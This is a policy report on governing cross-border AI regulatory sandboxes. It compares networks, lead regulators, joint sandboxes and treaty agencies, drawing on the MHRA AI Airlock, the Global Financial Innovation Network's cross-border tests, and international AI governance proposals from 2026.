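# Multilateral governance of cross-border AI regulatory experiments: the options compared with the IAEA and other international bodies

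## What a cross-border AI regulatory experiment is

A cross-border AI regulatory experiment is a trial of an AI system in which authorities from two or more countries take part to find out both whether the system works and how to regulate it. "Experiment" is used broadly here. The CRI's *Regulators' Experimentation Toolkit*, a Canadian government handbook, applies the term to any trial of a product, service or process meant to produce evidence for designing or running a set of rules.

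The best-known form of regulatory experiment is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which a firm tests a product for a limited time under agreed conditions. Some regulators suspend particular rules during the test, while others suspend none and offer advice and a tailored test. When authorities of two or more countries run a sandbox under shared terms, it is called a joint sandbox. No definition of a sandbox is generally accepted, according to *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, the OECD's summary of what officials from seven countries told it in November 2025.

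The idea of a regulatory sandbox came from finance. In November 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, published plans for a scheme in which businesses could try out products "without incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The Treasury had asked it to find out whether such a scheme was feasible. An unauthorised firm that provides financial services commits a criminal offence (Ferguson, 2016), so a start-up could not try an idea on even a few real customers without a licence. The word "sandbox" came from programming, where developers run unfinished code in a closed environment so that it cannot damage anything else. The FCA took its first applications in 2016, and the tests ran in the live market with safeguards for customers.

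Several other activities go by similar names. A technical testbed gives developers data, computing power or software for trying out a system, and does not require a regulator to be involved. The Datasphere Initiative, a think tank on data governance, calls these testbeds "operational sandboxes". Its *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes worldwide, of which 23 are operational, 49 are regulatory and 18 mix the two. The 23 operational ones, about a quarter of the total, are not sandboxes in the sense used here.

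In real-world testing under ordinary law, by contrast, a firm tests its product in a hospital or on a road, obeys every rule that applies, and deals with the regulator as any other firm would. The term "real-world testing" can mislead because it is also used in sandboxes, sometimes with a different meaning.

In a joint evaluation, public bodies of several countries test the same AI model by an agreed method and compare their results. The evaluation is not aimed at a product launch, and nobody licenses a product or waives a rule.

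### One product in a national sandbox

Suppose a small company has written software that reads chest scans and marks possible tumours for a radiologist to check. The company takes the software through the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened in 2024.

To enter the sandbox, the company must meet the criteria in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application*. It must show that its software could benefit patients, is innovative and raises a difficulty for the existing rules, and that a trial is ready to begin. A product that fits the existing rules is therefore not eligible. The company qualifies because it wants to retrain its software every few months and cannot tell how large a change would require a new assessment. For the round that began in 2025, the MHRA received 51 applications, interviewed a shortlist and accepted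 seven.

The company then signs confidentiality and commitment agreements. It pays no fee, but it funds its own studies and has to find its own data and hospital.

Over the next two months or so, the company and the regulator write the testing plan together. It sets out what they will test, on whom, with which safeguards, how they will measure success, and the grounds for stopping. Meanwhile, MHRA staff review the laws, standards and guidance relevant to the product for gaps, ambiguities and outdated provisions.

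The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes three settings for testing. For the scan reader, the simulation setting would be a workshop in which clinicians, regulators and patient representatives discuss scenarios, such as an update that catches more tumours but also raises more false alarms. In the virtual setting, the company runs the software on stored scans with known outcomes. In the real-world setting, it installs the software in a hospital but keeps the output out of decisions about patients. The MHRA adds that "real-world" here means testing with retrospective or synthetic data, not a clinical investigation. An official in another country who reads the phrase in an Airlock report might well assume that the testing went further. In the 2025–26 round, testing lasted about five months and analysis took another month.

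Such tests can find problems that a laboratory test of accuracy would miss. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) records that, during the pilot, a monitoring tool running at two hospital sites detected a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience all contributed.

At the end, the company writes up its case and the authority produces an exit report on what was tested and found. The company does not get permission to sell. When the MHRA announced the pilot's participants, it stated that selection was not a regulatory approval, so the scan reader still has to pass the ordinary assessment, though with better evidence and a clearer view of the rules. Eleven innovators have been through the scheme so far, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, and a third phase opened in October 2026.

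### The same product in two countries

Now add a second country, with its own device regulator and its own hospital.

The two countries have different laws. They may put the software in different risk classes, and one regulator may have no power to relax a rule that the other can waive. A testing plan that satisfies both regulators will either tend towards the stricter rule on each point or split into national annexes, whose tests may no longer measure the same thing.

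A company in a joint test also has more authorities to satisfy. Even within one country, AI falls under several bodies, including device regulators and data protection offices. The OECD reports that Luxembourg's sandbox brings together 11 authorities and innovation bodies. In a joint test, the company could face two such groups. A common remedy is a lead regulator, which acts as the company's single contact and coordinates the other authorities.

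The data may also be hard to share, because scans are health records and the law of either country may forbid sending them abroad. The testers can instead send the software to each hospital, which runs it on its own scans, so that only the scores cross the border. This eases the privacy problem but makes the results harder to interpret, since a gap between the two scores may come from the software, the patients or the scanners. Separating these causes is hard even within one country. The MHRA spent part of a February 2026 workshop on how slide preparation, scanner hardware and image quality affect the performance of AI used in diagnostic tests.

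Liability is even less clear. If something goes wrong in the second hospital, the injured patient might sue the hospital, the company or conceivably the authority that agreed to the plan, and the two countries' laws may differ on who is liable. Uncertainty about liability already keeps companies out of national sandboxes, according to the Datasphere Initiative.

Regulators in one country may give little weight to a successful test in another. Under mutual acceptance, one country's authorities rely on test evidence produced under another's supervision. Without it, the company may have to repeat the work. One person the Datasphere Initiative consulted wished that regulators worldwide would one day recognise the results of a single sandbox. The Initiative finds that products leaving a sandbox often struggle to reach the market, particularly in another jurisdiction, and that a regulator's informal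 assurances do not always lead to approval.

Authorities can settle these points in advance, using instruments that differ greatly in legal force. A binding agreement is a treaty or other instrument that creates obligations in international or supranational law. A memorandum of understanding is a written, usually non-binding record of how authorities intend to work together. In a peer review, experts from other countries examine one country's regulator or rules against a common standard.

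### How many there are

The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide in January 2025. Only 31 of them, in 23 countries, were national AI sandboxes, and six of those had only been announced. The think tank described cross-border collaboration as underdeveloped. Its latest mapping, which runs to 2 July 2026, lists 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries, including 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries.

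The jump from 31 to 90 overstates the growth. The newer list includes local and multi-country schemes, sandboxes in which AI is one technology among several, and projects that are not called sandboxes, such as a computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2015. Going by launch dates, 69 of the newer list's entries had started by the end of 2024 and another 21 by May 2026, which is still fast growth but far less than a tripling.

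Seven of the 90 are multi-country, so at most seven are joint sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative warns that a scheme with participants from several countries is not necessarily cross-border, a term it keeps for cases where the authorities coordinate. The Asian Development Bank's programme is open to firms and universities across much of Asia, but that doesn't show whether the regulators there work together. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the OECD offers as proof that cross-border sandboxes work, raises the same doubt because it was one country's scheme with international participants. It matched 17 organisations that use AI, from nine countries, with 16 specialist testers from the US, the UK and Europe. A partnership between the British and Singaporean financial regulators, which offers firms test environments in both countries, comes closer to being cross-border.

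### Whether to run them at all

Companies that sell in several countries face overlapping rules and repeat similar tests for each regulator. A joint test could reduce this repetition, and the Datasphere Initiative reports that businesses of every size say access to several markets at once would encourage them to take part. Regulators could also learn from conditions in each other's countries. In the Singapore pilot, a chatbot that handled English queries safely leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin. An English-speaking regulator working alone could easily have missed this fault.

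The OECD also worries about "jurisdiction hopping", its name for regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm picks the country with the most convenient rules or the most lenient supervisor. Shared terms remove this incentive among the countries that adopt them, but a firm can still choose a lenient country that stays outside, so the benefit depends heavily on who joins. All of these arguments are about what joint tests could do, because too few have taken place for anyone to have measured the savings.

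In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen doubts that regulators should open sandboxes at all. She argues that the rules a sandbox relaxes exist to protect the public, while the gains from relaxing them go first to the participating firms. Ten years of financial sandboxes have not disproved this. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the British sandbox helped young firms raise capital. But they could not rule out that investors simply took admission as a sign of official approval, and they did not claim that the public was better off.

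Firms also don't always leave sandboxes when they should. Allen cites research on crypto trading platforms in a sandbox run by Canadian securities regulators. The platforms still could not comply with the law when their time ran out, and the regulators let the exemptions continue rather than close the businesses. Sandboxes are also expensive. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report by a UN adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre had badly underestimated the resources needed, and the report concluded that an office giving advice could often achieve similar results for less.

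Allen also argued that generative AI does too little to deserve special treatment, but her examples were the mistakes of 2024's models, and this part of her case has aged badly. Her argument about lost protections does not depend on it.

Defenders reply that sandboxes mainly produce regulatory learning, and that innovation is a poor measure of their success. On this view, a test can succeed even if the product fails, provided the regulator learns something about its own rules. The AI Airlock fits this view fairly well. Patients give up little protection because no output from the software reaches a treatment decision, and the MHRA has made specific findings. In the pilot, it found that British device law does not define whether or how synthetic data can serve as evidence of compliance. In the second phase, it found that people check an AI system less closely as they get used to it, so human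 review may become a weaker safeguard over time.

Allen also replies that these lessons are skewed because only volunteers take part. A regulator learns nothing from a sandbox about firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or about firms that deny the law applies to them. The Airlock's figures partly support her, since micro and small enterprises submitted 76% of the applications for its second phase and large ones 8%. The regulator also has to use what it learns, and the most consistent feedback in the independent evaluation of that phase was that the MHRA should turn its insights into clearer guidance. The argument that regulators learn from sandboxes therefore holds for a sandbox that suspends few rules and publishes its findings. But when a regulator waives consumer protections, there is still no good answer to Allen's demand for evidence of a public benefit.

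Two of her points apply especially to joint sandboxes. First, a regulator that has chosen a firm and helped it through a trial wants the firm to succeed, so it may be reluctant to tell foreign regulators what went wrong. Second, many governments open sandboxes partly to show that they welcome new technology. If all the countries in a joint sandbox offer the same terms, none stands out, so the governments most eager to attract firms have a reason not to join. The financial regulators' joint tests, in which two of 38 applicants reached live testing, have left her pessimistic about joint sandboxes in general.

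## Choosing what the joint body does and what kind of body it is

Governments that decide to test AI together have to choose what their joint body will do and what kind of body it will be. Public debate usually starts with the kind of body, often with a call for "an IAEA for AI". The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, arranges reviews of national safety regulators and helps poorer countries use nuclear techniques, so two ministers who both want an IAEA for AI may want quite different things.

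It is safer to decide what the joint body does before deciding what kind of body it is. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed eight things an international body might do about advanced AI, then asked which institutions could do them. For harmonising national rules, they saw a use for setting standards and helping countries apply them, but none for monitoring compliance. For managing rivalry between states, they saw a use for monitoring compliance, but none for the other two.

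The company with the scan reader has a harmonisation problem. It wants the second country's regulator to rely on evidence gathered under the first country's regulator, which doesn't require anyone to inspect a government. Ho and colleagues add that states may find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring. A government that uses the IAEA as its template could therefore spend years negotiating over inspections that neither its companies nor its regulators need.

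It can make sense to start with the institution, because treaties are rare and officials may have to use whichever body already exists or whichever one their ministers will fund. They still have to ask early on what that body may lawfully do. Organisations do take on new work as their members come to trust them, but a body founded for discussion cannot become an inspectorate unless its members consent again, and those with the most to hide can refuse.

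### Six functions, from least to most authority given up

Exchanging information requires the least of a state. Regulators tell each other what they are testing, what went wrong and what their rules require, and each chooses what to hold back. British and Norwegian ministers agreed to a similar arrangement in November 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two countries' AI institutes are to share good practice in testing and evaluation. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and the cooperation depends on each side's laws and available resources.

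When regulators run tests together, each gives up sole control of the testing plan. Each hospital still answers to its own country's regulator, and either regulator can withdraw. While a regulator takes part, it must accept compromises on safeguards, timing and measures of success.

Accepting another country's results goes further, because the regulator gives up the right to demand the test again. It still decides whether the product may go on sale, but it relies on evidence it did not supervise and will have to answer to its own country's patients if that evidence was poor. The two countries' rules must also be compatible. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call this regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, and distinguish it from technical interoperability, which means connecting systems. If two regulators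 defined a missed tumour differently, neither could make much use of the other's scores, even if hospitals in the two countries could exchange scans easily.

Peer review examines whether a state's regulator has enough staff, legal powers and independence from the firms it supervises. Whether it should rank above mutual acceptance is debatable. Reviews usually end in recommendations, which a government can ignore, whereas mutual acceptance changes what reaches patients. The argument for ranking review higher is that it judges the state's own conduct, and a bad report can make every partner lose trust in the state at once. A cautious regulator may well want to see a review before it accepts anyone's results.

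Verifying compliance means having an outside body check whether states keep their commitments. Ho and colleagues describe methods that vary in how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) go further and check whether countries have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. This is close to a review of regulators. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them. This would partly resemble IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of declarations, measurement and inspection for detecting diversion of nuclear material. States may fear that such visits would expose their secrets to adversaries.

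Governments give up the most authority when they let a joint body order a test to stop. A national regulator can normally halt a sandbox test in its own country, so the power matters only when the joint body can overrule a regulator that wants the test to continue. Governments would need this power most in an emergency, when they are also least inclined to let outsiders decide.

These six functions are narrower than those in the academic typologies. Ho and colleagues list eight functions, half of which concern research and access: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The rest concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They group the functions into four possible institutions, namely an expert commission, a governance organisation,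 a partnership for access to AI, and a joint safety project. Almost everything a joint sandbox does would fall to the governance organisation. The monitoring category also includes audits, evaluations, certificates and licences, which makes it too broad for designing a joint test, since a country may willingly use a foreign evaluation but refuse a foreign licence.

*International AI Institutions*, a review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos from the same year, sorts proposals for new AI institutions into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. A joint sandbox belongs under coordination. The distinction between enforcement and emergency response is useful here because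 auditors can take months to check compliance, but stopping a dangerous test requires someone who can be reached at any hour.

### Five kinds of body

Suppose the scan reader is now in trial use on patients in both countries and begins to miss tumours in the second country's hospital. What happens next depends on the kind of joint body.

In a network of regulators, the regulator that noticed the fault would warn the others, and each would decide for itself what to do. Members make joint decisions by consensus. One member's staff or a small secretariat handles the paperwork, and the network has no power over its members or over firms. A memorandum of understanding is enough to set up the network, provided each member's domestic law lets it share confidential material.

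Where each test has a lead regulator, the lead would gather the facts and ask its counterpart to suspend the trial, but the counterpart would decide, because the hospital is in its territory. The lead's case officers do the work with only their domestic powers. Here too a memorandum is enough, together with a testing plan that every participating regulator approves. The arrangement is cheap and quick to set up. But the lead cannot make a slow partner act faster, and the expertise may be dispersed when the test ends and another authority leads the next one.

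A joint sandbox under one agreement would have a committee of the participating authorities, with a voting rule fixed in advance. The committee would select firms, approve a single testing plan and sign the exit report, and it could suspend the trial in both hospitals at once. Each authority would carry out that decision under its own law. Staff on loan from the authorities would run the sandbox day to day. A detailed memorandum may be enough to set this up if the authorities waive no rules and can each opt out. If they waive rules, each needs a domestic statute that permits it. If a majority vote is to bind an authority that voted against, they probably also need a binding agreement.

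A supranational office would order the company directly to switch the software off, without going through the national regulators. Permanent officials who take no instructions from national governments make the office's decisions, and they can demand documents or impose fines. An office can have these powers only where states have already transferred them by treaty and a law made under the treaty assigns them to the office. The European Union is the main example. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, though member states remain mostly responsible for sandboxes.

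A treaty agency deals with governments and would normally have no authority over the hospital or the company. Its staff could report the fault to the second country's government and to the agency's board, which might find that country in breach of its obligations. All the member states meet in a conference that sets the budget, a smaller board takes most decisions, and an international secretariat employs the experts and any inspectors. Such an agency needs at least a ratified treaty, and usually domestic laws that let the inspectors in.

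*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a body, an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time. The agency would assess national regulators, who would oversee the firms. Countries whose regulation it had not certified would be barred from importing advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to join. Ho and colleagues had suggested a similar incentive by analogy with aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. The ban would work only if the countries that make the chips were part of the agreement.

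### Which pairings fail

The table rates each pairing by whether the body would have the powers, the staff and the independence that the function calls for.

| Function | Network of regulators | Lead regulator | Joint sandbox | Supranational office | Treaty agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange information | Good fit | Good fit, for one test | Good fit | Works, but heavy | Works, but heavy |
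| Run tests together | Works for joint evaluations | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit within its territory | Fails for product trials |
| Accept each other's results | Works if members choose to | Works for one test | Good fit among members | Good fit | Works if the treaty requires it |
| Review regulators | Good fit | Fails | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Verify compliance | Fails where a state resists | Fails | Firms only | Good fit | Good fit |
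| Order a test to stop | Fails | Fails abroad | Works if law binds each authority | Good fit | Poor fit |

A network cannot verify much against a member's will, because it sees only what members show it. FATF has gone further than most networks by examining how countries enforce their rules, even though it has no founding treaty. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside FATF adopt its standards because they think doing so is in their own interest. But FATF's assessors work with the cooperation of the government they are assessing, and no network could search for a data centre that a government wanted to hide.

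A lead regulator is badly placed to review its partners, because it needs their goodwill to finish the test and one of them may lead the next one.

The members of a joint sandbox have a similar conflict of interest. Their committee can check whether a firm keeps to the testing plan, but if it also had to review the participating authorities, the authorities would be assessing themselves. They would also have the attachment to a chosen firm that Allen warns about. Governments can avoid this by having the joint sandbox run the trials and a separate network, with experts from countries that have no firm in the sandbox, review the regulators. This costs more and requires outsiders willing to do the work, but it is much easier than founding an agency.

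Treaty agencies are nearly useless for product trials because they don't license anything and their governing bodies move at the pace of diplomacy, while a sandbox test can be over in a few months. Ho and colleagues expect even standard-setting to be too slow for AI when many countries take part, and suggest that a governance organisation should work with faster expert bodies. An agency with its own laboratory could still evaluate a model on behalf of many countries. The agency can tell a government to stop a test, but the government may refuse.

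Choosing a body with more power than its function requires is a less obvious mistake, and it can cause delay. An agency created by treaty can circulate incident reports once parliaments have ratified the treaty, but regulators can start doing that next month under a memorandum.

### The proposals of 2026

The United Nations already has two bodies for AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Both exchange information. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other interested parties, and is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel closely resembles the expert commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. Their main worries were thin scientific evidence and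 political interference, and they wanted a clear buffer between the experts and governments. Neither UN body can test a product or check a state's conduct.

China then founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation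 organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative China's president proposed in 2023.

WAICO shows that a body's legal form is a poor guide to its function. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the founding agreement a treaty, so WAICO is a treaty agency in form. According to the RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. Published accounts of the agreement mention no inspectors, voting rules or power to bind members. A network could do most of WAICO's work without a treaty. The treaty adds a permanent headquarters and some prestige, and perhaps a basis for stronger powers if the members later agree on them.

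Leaders of a different group of countries proposed going further. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, bears the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. They ask companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

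Verification is near the top of the scale of authority, and no other 2026 text signed by governments goes as far. But the leaders promised only to explore it, and the institution they describe would call a meeting in an emergency but has no stated power to halt anything.

By the time the Dutch government released the text on 22 September, the number of countries had risen to 21. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not among them, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20. By 25 September the count stood at 26, still without the US and China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). President Trump instead brought together technology executives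 that month to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The UK, France and Japan did sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. It lists nine countries and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to creating a shared public repository. They plan no new body, although they will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help. Oversight stays with the national authorities, which leaves a gap because several of the companies are American and the US government did not sign. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration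 lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The complaint is fair if the aim is to constrain developers, but even without enforcement the common format could help make test results comparable, provided that the signatories publish in it.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres left open who would do the overseeing. He leaves office at the end of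 December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so someone else will have to bring governments together. The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mostly about investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

| Proposal | Main functions | Closest model | Backers | Notable absentees | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, July | Exchange information, align standards | Treaty agency in form, network in function | 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | US | AI in general |
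| Call for Control, September | Exchange information; explore verification | Treaty agency, if one follows | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, 26 countries within days | US and China; at the launch also the UK, France, Japan and India | Frontier models |
| Paris Declaration, November | Exchange information, make evaluations comparable | Network | Nine countries, including the UK, France and Japan, and nine companies | US, China, India | Frontier models |
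| Guterres's framework, November | Exchange information, comparable evaluations, independent oversight | Undecided | UN Secretary-General | No government has yet committed itself to a text | AI in general, with emphasis on powerful systems |

The groups of backers overlap. Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control, and five of the nine countries behind the Paris Declaration had already signed the Call.

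How much a country's absence matters depends on what the joint body does. A body meant to verify how companies develop frontier models can do little without the US and China, where most of those companies are based. Ho and colleagues say it is most important to include the countries whose firms are at the frontier. They also say that starting with a club of like-minded states would allow faster decisions but could make it harder to bring in other countries later. A joint sandbox for medical software needs only two willing regulators, and if a third country stays out, the participants lose only access to that country's market.

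None of the four proposals deals with regulatory sandboxes. The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration cover only frontier models. WAICO's work on technical standards might one day help two regulators compare their results, but only as a by-product. Guterres came closest in Barbados. In *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua that he called for comparable evaluations, common terminology and a stronger capacity in each country to check that AI systems work safely in local conditions. Such checks are much of what a sandbox does, but he proposed no scheme for countries to carry them out jointly.

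This neglect is probably deliberate. Ho and colleagues argue that AI is already so widely used that a global organisation should concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. A program that reads chest scans is very unlikely to qualify. Regulators who want to test one in two countries can therefore begin with a memorandum and a lead regulator, since they would gain little by waiting for any of these bodies.

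## Running one test with several national regulators: the Global Financial Innovation Network

Financial regulators have already tried to run joint tests without a treaty or common rules, with a lead regulator for each firm. Their Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) received 82 applications in two rounds between 2019 and 2021. Two of the applications ended in a live test.

The FCA proposed a "global sandbox" in early 2018, in which a firm could try one product in several countries. By August the proposal had become a network, partly so that regulators without a sandbox of their own could join. According to GFIN's *One Year On* (2019), the members agreed they were not trying to harmonise their rules, and each chose which strands of work to join. Members had to supply their own staff. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Formal launch of Global Financial Innovation Network and cross border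 testing pilot*, the network had no power over national law. Each regulator could therefore refuse any firm, and the others could not outvote it.

| | Pilot | First full cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Participating regulators | 17 | 23 |
| Application window | One month, early 2019 | Nine weeks, October to December 2020 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms selected to write a testing plan | 8 | 9 |
| Firms that reached a live test | 0 | 2 |

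### The pilot of 2019

The regulators invited applications without defining cross-border testing, because they assumed everyone knew what it meant. GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020), the network's account of the pilot, lists four things applicants took it to mean. Some firms had an inherently cross-border service, such as sending money abroad. A second group wanted to run the same test in several countries at once and compare the outcomes, and a third wanted to run tests one after another. A fourth group mainly wanted one regulator to introduce them to the next so they could enter a new market, and some of these firms applied to far more regulators than expected.

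A firm had to send a separate application to every regulator it wanted to work with. On average firms filed four to six, and some filed 14, though GFIN later gave the maximum as 17. The regulators then had to share the forms with each other to check that each firm's answers were consistent. Applicants also had no single place to look up what each regulator covered, so some applied to authorities with no power over their product. Hardly any large or international firms applied. GFIN suspected that one month was too short to apply, or that the benefit of taking part was unclear.

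Each regulator screened applications against its own criteria, its areas of interest and its capacity to support the test, according to Finadium's *FCA announces GFIN cross-border testing pilot next steps*. The eight firms that passed worked on testing plans with the regulators by email and telephone from May to October 2019, while a lead regulator handled questions and coordinated the work. None of the firms produced a plan that satisfied every regulator involved.

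Some of their products were unfinished, and others lacked partners abroad. The lack of partners was a particular problem for sellers of RegTech, software that helps regulated firms comply with the rules, because they often need a bank or another regulated company to test with before a sandbox will admit them. Starling Trust, whose software uses AI to spot risks in the culture and conduct of a company's staff, was working with regulators in Australia, Britain, Dubai and Hong Kong. Its founder, Stephen Scott, told Snaith and Kay of the Open Data Institute that there had been early questions about whether to find a different partner in each market. He did not blame the banks for moving slowly, because the software uses their sensitive internal data.

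That caution is a problem when a test is short. In its call for applicants, GFIN (2019) allowed six months for each trial unless the regulators agreed to extend it. A hospital would probably be at least as careful as a bank if a foreign start-up asked for access to patient scans, so the company with the scan reader should find its second hospital before it applies.

GFIN was too optimistic in June 2019 when it counted "enabling cross-border tests" among its first-year achievements. Seven months later, it reported that none of these tests had started.

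### The first full cohort, 2020 to 2021

Before trying again, the regulators agreed to define cross-border testing as a test "across more than one country or jurisdiction" and replaced the separate applications with a single digital form. They also published a compendium of what each regulator covers, what help it offers and what it requires of a firm, and extended the application window to nine weeks (GFIN, 2020). The new round had been due in the first half of 2020 but opened on 28 October.

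The single form was a sensible change, because national law required each regulator to make its own decision but did not require 14 separate descriptions of the same business. The form also removed most of the work of applying to an additional regulator. The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) had received six of the pilot's 44 applications. In the new round it received 18 of 38, and the British and Singaporean regulators received about 30 each. The five most popular regulators together received more than 120, so firms applied to an average of at least three of those five.

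Dubai may have become more attractive for other reasons. But *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022), GFIN's report on the cohort, reports that firms often chose many regulators, sometimes more than a dozen, without preparing for each one's criteria. They did so even though they had to give a reason for each country they picked. Other firms missed the deadline or never heard about the scheme.

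The partner problem also recurred. Some regulators would test only with firms that were authorised or had an authorised local partner. Several applicants had no partner and wrongly believed the regulators would find them one.

Assessment ran from January to March 2021. Each firm had its own lead regulator, which GFIN called a hub-and-spoke model. Each authority judged the firm against its own domestic criteria, which varied widely. For example, some sandboxes accepted only authorised firms. GFIN had written after receiving the pilot's applications that it needed a standardised way to assess eligibility, but by 2021 it had standardised the application form but not the criteria.

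Some products also needed a kind of approval that the regulator had never given, which made it hard to estimate the work involved. Despite the new definition, participating countries still understood cross-border testing differently. Some firms submitted concepts that were too early to test.

Nine firms passed. If a firm failed but looked promising, regulators could offer it help within one country, including a place in a domestic sandbox.

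From April the nine firms had to show that they could start testing within the next quarter. A new joint template let each firm write one testing plan for all its regulators, who could then discuss the same text. The lead regulator drew up the timetable, coordinated the decision on whether the firm was ready and told the firm the outcome, but it could not decide for the other regulators.

This stage was slow. The regulators had never done it before and misjudged how much staff time it would take. The leads had to keep in regular contact with firms and authorities across time zones, and the pandemic ruled out meetings in person, which made complicated products harder to understand. The rules for the round, in GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, also let either side withdraw at any point, even while designing the test.

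Two of the nine firms were ready for live testing. GFIN writes that the "remaining six" either withdrew or failed to get their regulators to agree to a plan. That leaves one firm unaccounted for, unless one of the figures is wrong.

The first live tests began in July 2021, two and a half years after the pilot's launch. GFIN had warned in 2019 that a delay of a few months can determine whether a young firm survives.

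### The two live tests

Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, makes software that reads companies' public disclosures and flags signs of misconduct or an approaching crisis. The Ontario Securities Commission led the test, with the securities regulators of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec. All four regulators are provincial, so the test crossed no national border, but it met GFIN's definition because each province is a separate jurisdiction.

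The regulators tried the software on sample documents and reported that it picked out probable warning signs in seconds, a task that would take a forensic analyst several hours. This is good evidence that the software is fast, but it says little about accuracy because GFIN published no rate of missed cases or false alarms.

The parties had also started the test without agreeing on how they would judge the product. When they discussed this in more detail, they concluded that Bedrock AI should turn it into SupTech, meaning software for supervisors. The test could continue because everyone was willing to adapt. Changing the product halfway through would have been much harder to justify if it had already been in use on patients.

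Business Reporting – Advisory Group (BR-AG), a Polish company, ran the more international test. The Bank of Lithuania led it, with the central banks of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the authorities for Abu Dhabi's and Astana's financial centres, and the Bermuda Monetary Authority taking part. BR-AG used its data platform to build a template for reporting climate and other sustainability risks, with separate versions for banks, investment firms and insurers. The testers compared the results with records that had already passed quality checks. GFIN called the results promising, and further work was planned to adapt the template to particular countries.

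Six authorities on two continents and an Atlantic island approved one test. But the product was a proof of concept for a reporting form, with no obvious way to harm consumers.

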